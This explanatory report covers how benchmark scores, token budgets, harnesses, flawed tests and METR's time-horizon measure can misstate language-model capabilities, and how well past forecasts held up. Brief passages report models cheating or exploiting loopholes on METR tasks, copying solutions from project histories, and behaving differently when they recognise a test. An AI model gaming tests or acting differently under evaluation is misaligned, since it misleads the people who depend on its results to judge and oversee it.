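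A fixed token limit leads assessors to underestimate models most on long tasks. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, and compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each with the time a skilled person would need. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The hour-long task is 60 times as long as the one-minute task but takes about 1,000 times as many tokens. (AISI reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which roughly fits these figures only if it describes how human time grows with tokens rather than the reverse.) A simulated attack on a computer network called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An assessor who set the limit at ten million would have recorded a failure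 for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more tokens.

The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. It is also based only on tasks that some model solved, so it can't show that a larger budget would let a model solve a task that none has solved.

HealthBench is the clearest case in which more tokens did not help, as all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack, and that a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible explanations, including gaps in the models' medical knowledge and a grader that cannot recognise better answers.

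How failed runs end can also show whether the token budget was too small. On FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have corrected many of the wrong answers. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback ended because the tokens ran out, so failures among them are weaker evidence that the model can't do the tasks.

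Beyond some point, a larger budget only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular looks for that point by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts costing $1, 25% of attempts costing $10 and 30% of attempts costing $40. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and about $133. The $10 budget is the best value, but an assessor who wants to know what a wealthy attacker could achieve still needs the result for the $40 budget.

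Unequal budgets distort comparisons with people too. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by METR researchers and posted by joelbkr, gives several examples. On PaperBench, in which participants reproduce published machine-learning research, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a person would need a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars in labor, while running an agent costs at most a few dollars. The researchers expect recent models to do much better with equal resources, but they did not rerun these tests. They also say they don't know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

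Their expectation has some support from METR's own RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. METR's staff thought the tasks were far beyond the models of 2024 and that scores would soon level off as agents made more attempts. The scores kept rising. The agents could see their score on each attempt, so software could keep the best one, which is not possible in most research.

### The harness and the connection to the model

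The harness can matter as much as the budget. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. A reader could easily mistake a 15-point gap for the improvement from one generation of models to the next. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization significantly upgraded its own harness for this benchmark in February 2026, so part of any rise in its scores around that date may come from the new harness.

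The instructions matter less on simpler tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and degrees of randomness. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Faults in the connection to a model can distort an assessment far more. Several companies run the same open models on their own computers, and Epoch AI tested some of these models through different companies. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through the best of them and below 40% through the worst. Some companies refused requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers for the experiment, although it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. Other faults are harder to notice. One company failed to pass on the setting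 that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model did equally well at all three levels, and an assessor might have concluded that longer reasoning made no difference.

According to Epoch AI, an assessor can compare models by running them all in one standard harness. To find out how much the best systems can do, however, the assessor has to use the leading commercial products, even though their results are harder to reproduce. A harness built for one model may also have been tuned to the benchmark, and the score would then exaggerate how well the model does elsewhere.

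### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has both kinds of result. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore to discover the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. People can solve all of the games, but the best language model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

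In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the record of earlier steps.

ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, about 62 points, is therefore mostly due to better models. The harness accounts for the other 37 points, since the model was the same. But this split depends on which change is counted first. The figures don't show how Opus 4.6 would have done with equally good support from its own developer. If it would still have scored near zero, the second harness helps only a model that is already strong, and the 37 points come from the model and harness together. Developers also had more than five months to prepare their models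 for games of this kind, so the 62 points need not all reflect a general ability to explore unfamiliar situations.

The second result helps explain the failures in the first. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, and better support for handling a long record recovered almost all of the points it had missed. Its difficulty was probably less in working out the rules than in keeping and using what it had already learned. An assessor who saw only the first score might have blamed Astra's reasoning.

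### Tests that reject correct answers

A model can be given every advantage and still be marked as failing because the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

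In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing program read a certain kind of annotation. Its tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never gives, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the task did not mention. One of these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

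These flaws pushed scores down. They affect at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, but the exact share is unknown because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 usually solved. METR's reviewers rarely found a correct fix that had been rejected, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that models failed. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because few fair tasks remained unsolved.

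Contamination pushed scores up on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that the model recalled from a program's release notes. Contamination therefore partly offsets the effect of unfair tests, and it does so more for models that had more of the answers in their training data.

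OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and programmers reviewing them separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Most of these flaws again penalise good work, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are vague or misleading. But some tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions, which the programmers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. Copying also inflated some scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some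 models took solutions from the projects' histories.

The best published score was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for 69 of these. The model must have passed the rest by guessing unstated requirements or reproducing memorized answers, unless the programmers were too quick to call tasks broken. Because flaws can raise a score as well as lower it, adding back the share of faulty tasks doesn't recover a model's true score.

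Errors in the FrontierMath benchmark mostly lowered models' scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A wrong reference answer nearly always lowers scores on a test like this, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. If every error had been of this kind, a perfect model could have scored no more than 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated how much mathematics they could do.

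### One model and one try

Most benchmark scores come from a single model answering each question once. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how much better a collection of models could do, using ten answers to every question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for sending each question to a suitable model, so they have a commercial interest in finding a large gain.

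On average, the best single model for each benchmark scored 82.4%. If an ideal program had sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, the average would have been 88.8%. If a perfect judge had instead seen ten answers from each model and picked a correct one whenever there was one, the average would have been 95.2%.

The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, which is easy to misread. The 82% is the average reduction in errors across the benchmarks, and the corresponding figure for the ideal choice of model is 54%. This average gives great weight to tests that models had nearly mastered. On one set of short Python problems, for example, a rise in score from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction in errors. Even with the perfect judge, the average score rose by only 12.8 points.

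Fowler and colleagues did correct for the exaggeration that comes from picking a model because it happened to score well. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each tries ten times, the luckiest will on average be right about 79% of the time. Anyone who picks that model and reports its record will claim an advantage that does not exist. The correction lowered their estimate for the ideal choice of model from 89.4% to 88.8%.

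The main weakness is the assumption of a perfect judge, whose cost the researchers acknowledge they leave out of their calculation. Choosing the right answer from 210 candidates may be as hard as answering the question. On GPQA-Diamond, the judge raises the score from 94% to 100%. But each question has four options, so a perfect judge choosing among 21 random guesses would find the right answer 99.8% of the time. The ten-answer version also costs an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model.

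The result is more realistic where a good checker exists. Lean can pick out a valid formal proof from a thousand attempts, and a company with thorough software tests can discard programs that fail them. In those settings, a score for one try understates what the models can deliver. For a legal opinion or a diagnosis, the benefit of extra attempts depends on how well somebody can recognise the best answer, which Fowler and colleagues did not measure.

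Splitting a fixed number of tokens across several short runs can raise a model's score, but not always. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, despite the more generous scoring, because each run had too few tokens to get far.

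### Old models and awareness of tests

Assessments can be out of date by the time they appear, because developers release new models while researchers run their experiments, write them up and wait, often for months, for peer review. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A study that tested the best model at the start of that period and appeared at the end would have understated the best available score by 57 points, even if all its measurements were correct. The benchmark's faults make the exact figure doubtful, but the study would still have understated what the best model could do.

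A test result can become an underestimate when someone restates it in the present tense. No model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but the claim that "language models cannot solve ARC-AGI-3" was wrong within months. Readers often can't correct such a claim, since fewer than a fifth of the papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit gave the date of the test. Studies that argue for higher estimates also go out of date. The best of the 2025 models that Fowler and colleagues tested solved 40.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, some of them newer, with larger budgets and repeated answers, and these averaged 65.7% on single runs of the same benchmark.

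Testing methods also become outdated. An assessor who read in early 2025 that extra tokens rarely help in cybersecurity would have had good reason to set a low token limit. By the end of that year, the same limit would have kept the newest models from showing part of what they could do, and a series of low scores would have seemed to confirm that the limit was high enough.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, as OpenAI reported in a post in late 2026. The study measured the models' conduct rather than their capability, so it doesn't show that they scored too low on difficult tasks. If a model did perform worse whenever it recognised a test, a larger budget or a better harness might not reveal this.

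## Can the length of a task measure what a model can do?

Benchmark scores are hard to compare across years because researchers replace each test once the best models have nearly mastered it. In March 2025 METR proposed a scale that could outlast individual tests, measuring a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody had built a test both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the best models of 2025. By measuring tasks in human time, METR could put three very different sets of them on one graph.

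The graph spread far beyond the field, and many people misread it. A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in five hours.

### From human timings to a curve

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin breaks the original suite into 66 tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven research tasks that take at least eight hours. METR paid people to attempt the tasks. Some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, according to the blog emptysqua.re. METR left those attempts out and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people need 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as √(30 × 120) = 60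 minutes long. If nobody completed a task successfully, METR estimated the time.

METR then runs a model several times on each task, with a token limit high enough that more tokens would hardly help. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program becomes. For these, METR picks a score that a person reached in a known time, and the model passes if it does at least as well.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve of the model's success against the logarithm of human time:

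P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the human time for a task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h. The odds of success are (h / t)ᵝ. Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 60 minutes and β = 1:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 to 1 | 94% |
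| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. The flatter the curve, the further apart the two horizons are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. It was 9% of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles.

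In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of why models fail at longer tasks. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves with each additional h minutes, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Ord's formula is the continuous version of the formula for compounding errors. It gives an 80% horizon that is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR found. The formula predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve gives 80%. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, it predicts 6% and METR's curve gives 31%. The model therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant risk implies, and less often on long ones.

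The different shapes of the two curves explain only a little of this gap. A logistic curve with the same height and slope as Ord's at the 50% point would put the 80% horizon at 37% of the 50% horizon, still far from 9%. Measurement error could explain more, because METR had few long tasks and wide margins of error.

If the gap is real, no single failure rate fits all the tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate. Suppose a model always fails a fifth of tasks at every length and has Ord's constant risk on the rest. Its success rate starts at 80% and falls as tasks get longer, so its 80% horizon is zero even if its 50% horizon is many hours. Jagged capability would produce this pattern. So an assessor who knows only the 50% horizon can't assume the 80% horizon is a third of it.

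### How the measure reached its limit in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 earlier models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks the larger suite was also too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
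|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) |

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks the model usually solves and others it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not estimate its limit with any precision. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and people took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. Lee points out that the doubling could have been an accident of measurement, and quotes David Rein of METR warning that the estimates are very noisy.

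A flat curve makes the noise worse. With Claude Opus 4.5's β, doubling the odds of success on every task, which raises a 50% success rate to 67%, more than triples the horizon. A few long tasks that a model happens to solve can therefore change its horizon by many hours.

METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. AISI had the same difficulty with its cybersecurity tasks. It could calculate horizons only by limiting runs to 2.5 million tokens, because the models succeeded too often with larger budgets.

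METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, and it broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had tested. METR normally counts attempts that do this as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR considered none of its estimates robust.

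The 270-hour figure is less credible because METR got it by extending the curve far beyond its longest tasks, which take a person about a day. The 11.3-hour figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. But it is the better guide for users, who usually can't use work that a model has faked.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work that matters for AI research. The researchers added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT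 Technology Review.

On tasks that software can check, the horizon has kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He took the figures from The Information, so they have passed through two news outlets, but they fit the earlier results fairly well. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months.

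Models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result would be more informative with a comparison to people's designs, many of which are probably not useful either. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The gap is consistent with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did the engineering for two research projects but chose their evidence badly. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on that experiment, welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. A horizon of a work week therefore describes performance on tasks with a checkable answer. METR's method can't easily produce a similar figure for judgement, because two competent people may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation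 is good, and so about when the task is finished.

### Artificial tasks

Witkin first objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work. He cites five differences that METR itself listed in its original paper: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy. None of the models it had tested by early 2025 solved more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

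That figure alone doesn't separate the effect of messiness from the effect of length. If the messier tasks were also longer, as seems likely, models would have solved fewer of them anyway. The figure also describes models that are now well behind the best. But the objection is sound, and METR largely accepted it by admitting the differences and using more open-ended tests in November. Artificial tasks make the horizon too long as a measure of ordinary work.

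Data from inside AI companies give some idea of how much too long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents that succeed at slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, far less than a work week. Fitting METR's curve to the table gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The 80% horizon would have risen much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two figures a month are too few for a proper estimate, but they show that how fast progress looks can depend on the success rate chosen.

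In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam focuses on the 80% success rate. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR's scale overstates these horizons by factors of 41 and 33, respectively. These factors are less precise than they look because they compare real work with projections from a general index of model ability, not with horizons METR measured.

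Witkin also suspects that models had seen some answers in training. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied the 97 software tasks, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Contamination would also make the horizon too long, by an unknown amount. The newest long tasks may be less affected, but only if METR has kept them private.

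### Few and unrepresentative timings

Witkin considers the human timings a worse problem than the tasks. METR based them on 286 successful attempts at the 97 software tasks, about three per task, by engineers it found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. With so few people per task, the time for any one task is very uncertain.

He also argues that METR's pay of $50 to $100 an hour rewarded slow work, which would make the horizon too long. METR also paid bonuses, which weaken this argument. Engineers who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest received another bonus of the full rate multiplied by that time. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, working an hour longer earned an extra $80, while finishing first earned an extra $320. Engineers with a reasonable chance of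 being fastest had good reason to hurry, but those who expected to lose could still earn more by taking longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to test how much the human timings matter. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

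The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the timings are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change it. For example, METR may have found stronger engineers for its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check this.

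METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which makes the horizon too short. If one engineer finishes in two hours and two others give up after six, a recorded time of two hours understates how hard the task is. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The choice of engineers can matter even more. They were skilled but new to the tasks, and someone who works in the field every day may be up to ten times as fast. Naam says METR recognised this gap. If so, the horizon is much too long for a company deciding whether a model can replace its own specialists, and a 40-hour task might take a specialist only four hours. METR's timings are about right for a company that would otherwise hire a newcomer. The gap in speed could explain much of the difference between METR's results and OpenAI's.

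The newest tasks add to the uncertainty. At METR's original rates, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses, and three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million. Estimating the times is cheaper, but the lengths assigned to the longest tasks then depend on how well people guess.

### Human time and the 50% bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, who helped to build the Winograd schema test, praise METR's tasks and most of its technical report but reject its scale. They doubt that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of how hard it is for a machine. One of METR's tasks is to write software that matches payments across currencies and time zones. People took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to do this, but it may be easier for a model than some task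 that takes a person ten minutes.

METR needs only for models to succeed less often as tasks get longer. Within software this holds well enough to fit a curve, but length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. METR itself says that a horizon would predict performance on a new task *if* it were stable across tasks. The objection makes the published horizons an uncertain guide to any other kind of work, and nearly useless for tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture, but it doesn't imply that they are too long or too short for METR's own tasks.

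Marcus also objects to the 50% bar. In May 2026 many people took Mythos Preview's result to mean that nobody could measure the best models anymore. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95% success. He was right about 80%, where the horizon was about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. METR also publishes the 80% graph, but it gets less attention.

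Readers who take "can do" to mean "does reliably" will be misled by the 50% bar, although it does not bias the measurement. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's formula gives four minutes. METR has too few tasks to tell which is closer, and a few faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%. The graph is therefore least informative about the success rates people need to leave a model unsupervised.

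METR acknowledges that raising a success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. It suggests measuring reliability as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each additional point means one-tenth as many failures.

### Comparing costs instead of lengths

A time horizon also becomes uninformative if a model does better than people on every task that people can finish. METR has described several alternatives that compare what people and agents achieve with the same budget. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person. For example, an agent might speed up a program more than a person could with $100, but less than a person could with $10,000. The expenditure horizon is the budget in between at which the person catches up.

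If the person never catches up, this measure has no finite value either. In that case, METR suggests choosing a fixed result and dividing the cost of having a person reach it by the cost of having an agent reach it. If a person costs $2,000 and an agent costs $50, the ratio is 40, and it can keep rising as agents get cheaper. But the ratio still requires a result that somebody can score. METR didn't have one when it asked models to design evaluations, so it had to rely on its staff's opinions.

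## How accurate have forecasts of language model capabilities been?

Governments and companies also need forecasts to plan for models that do not exist yet. Since 2021, most forecasts of benchmark scores that people wrote down in advance have been too low. Predictions about jobs and companies have more often been too high, with some important exceptions.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the scores at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The first forecasts came due in June 2022:

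| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead a network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was about 7%. Forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year and to pass 50% in 2025, but it passed 50% in 2022. Steinhardt had thought these forecasts were surprisingly high.

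The error on MATH came from Google's announcement of a single model, Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Google's researchers listed the previous best published score as 6.9%, so if the contest had closed a week earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. Scores often jump like this, so accuracy at a single deadline is a poor test of whether a forecaster understood the trend.

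The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held it between June and October 2022, with specialists in AI and other fields and with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with the results. These are the average chances they had given to what happened by the middle of 2025:

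| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for AI winning an olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four questions, but they still gave each actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

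If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better training in step-by-step reasoning helps with several of these tests, so the four misses may be related.

In 2021, two AI safety researchers also estimated the probability of the gold medal for 2025, while arguing about how suddenly AI would improve. Both thought it would probably not happen, with Eliezer Yudkowsky giving it at least 16% and Paul Christiano 8%. Because Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, the result is weak evidence for his side of the argument.

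FRI now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and for METR's time horizons were again too low. The institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2025 the median expert gave AI about a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September 2026. The forecast didn't rule out success that early, but it suggests that the experts thought it unlikely.

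Yann LeCun made a more categorical prediction on a podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. GPT-4 answered such questions easily in March 2023. LeCun may have been nearly right that no text explains this, since few people write such things down, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what text explicitly states. Saying "never" also amounts to assigning a probability of zero, which gets the worst possible Brier score if the event occurs.

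### Jobs and companies

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that image-recognition networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and American hospitals still compete for radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology.

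Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His forecast was closer to correct on that narrower question, since networks have matched specialists in tests on particular kinds of scan. But his advice about training depended on whether networks could do the whole job, which also includes talking to doctors and patients, deciding which scans to take and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

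Leaders of AI companies made similar predictions about agents. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey later that year, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in some part of the business. Some companies were therefore using agents, but there was little sign that agents had materially changed companies' output. Altman's prediction can't strictly be called wrong, because he wrote only that these changes "may" happen.

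Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had not limited the prediction to those companies, and nothing suggests it was true of the software industry as a whole.

The most detailed predictions came in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research by 2027. In early 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best model in the scenario scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the best actual score was about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

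That miss is partly due to the benchmark, because the flawed tasks that OpenAI's audit found made 85% barely attainable. The predictions without numbers are harder to grade. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit this well, but the prediction had no deadline and no definition of frightening people, so it can't be scored.

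The group AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025. On balance, the benchmark forecasts were close to the results, but forecasters greatly underestimated the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue, which reached about $30 billion, nearly twice the median forecast.

### Dates for general AI

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will appear. At the end of 2024, the median forecast was 2031. In July 2026, it was October 2032, although benchmark scores had risen greatly in between.

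Part of the shift comes from time passing without the event. Suppose a forecaster is certain an event will happen within ten years and thinks it equally likely at any time in that period. Their median forecast is five years away. If a year passes without the event, nine years remain, and the median date is half a year later than before, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

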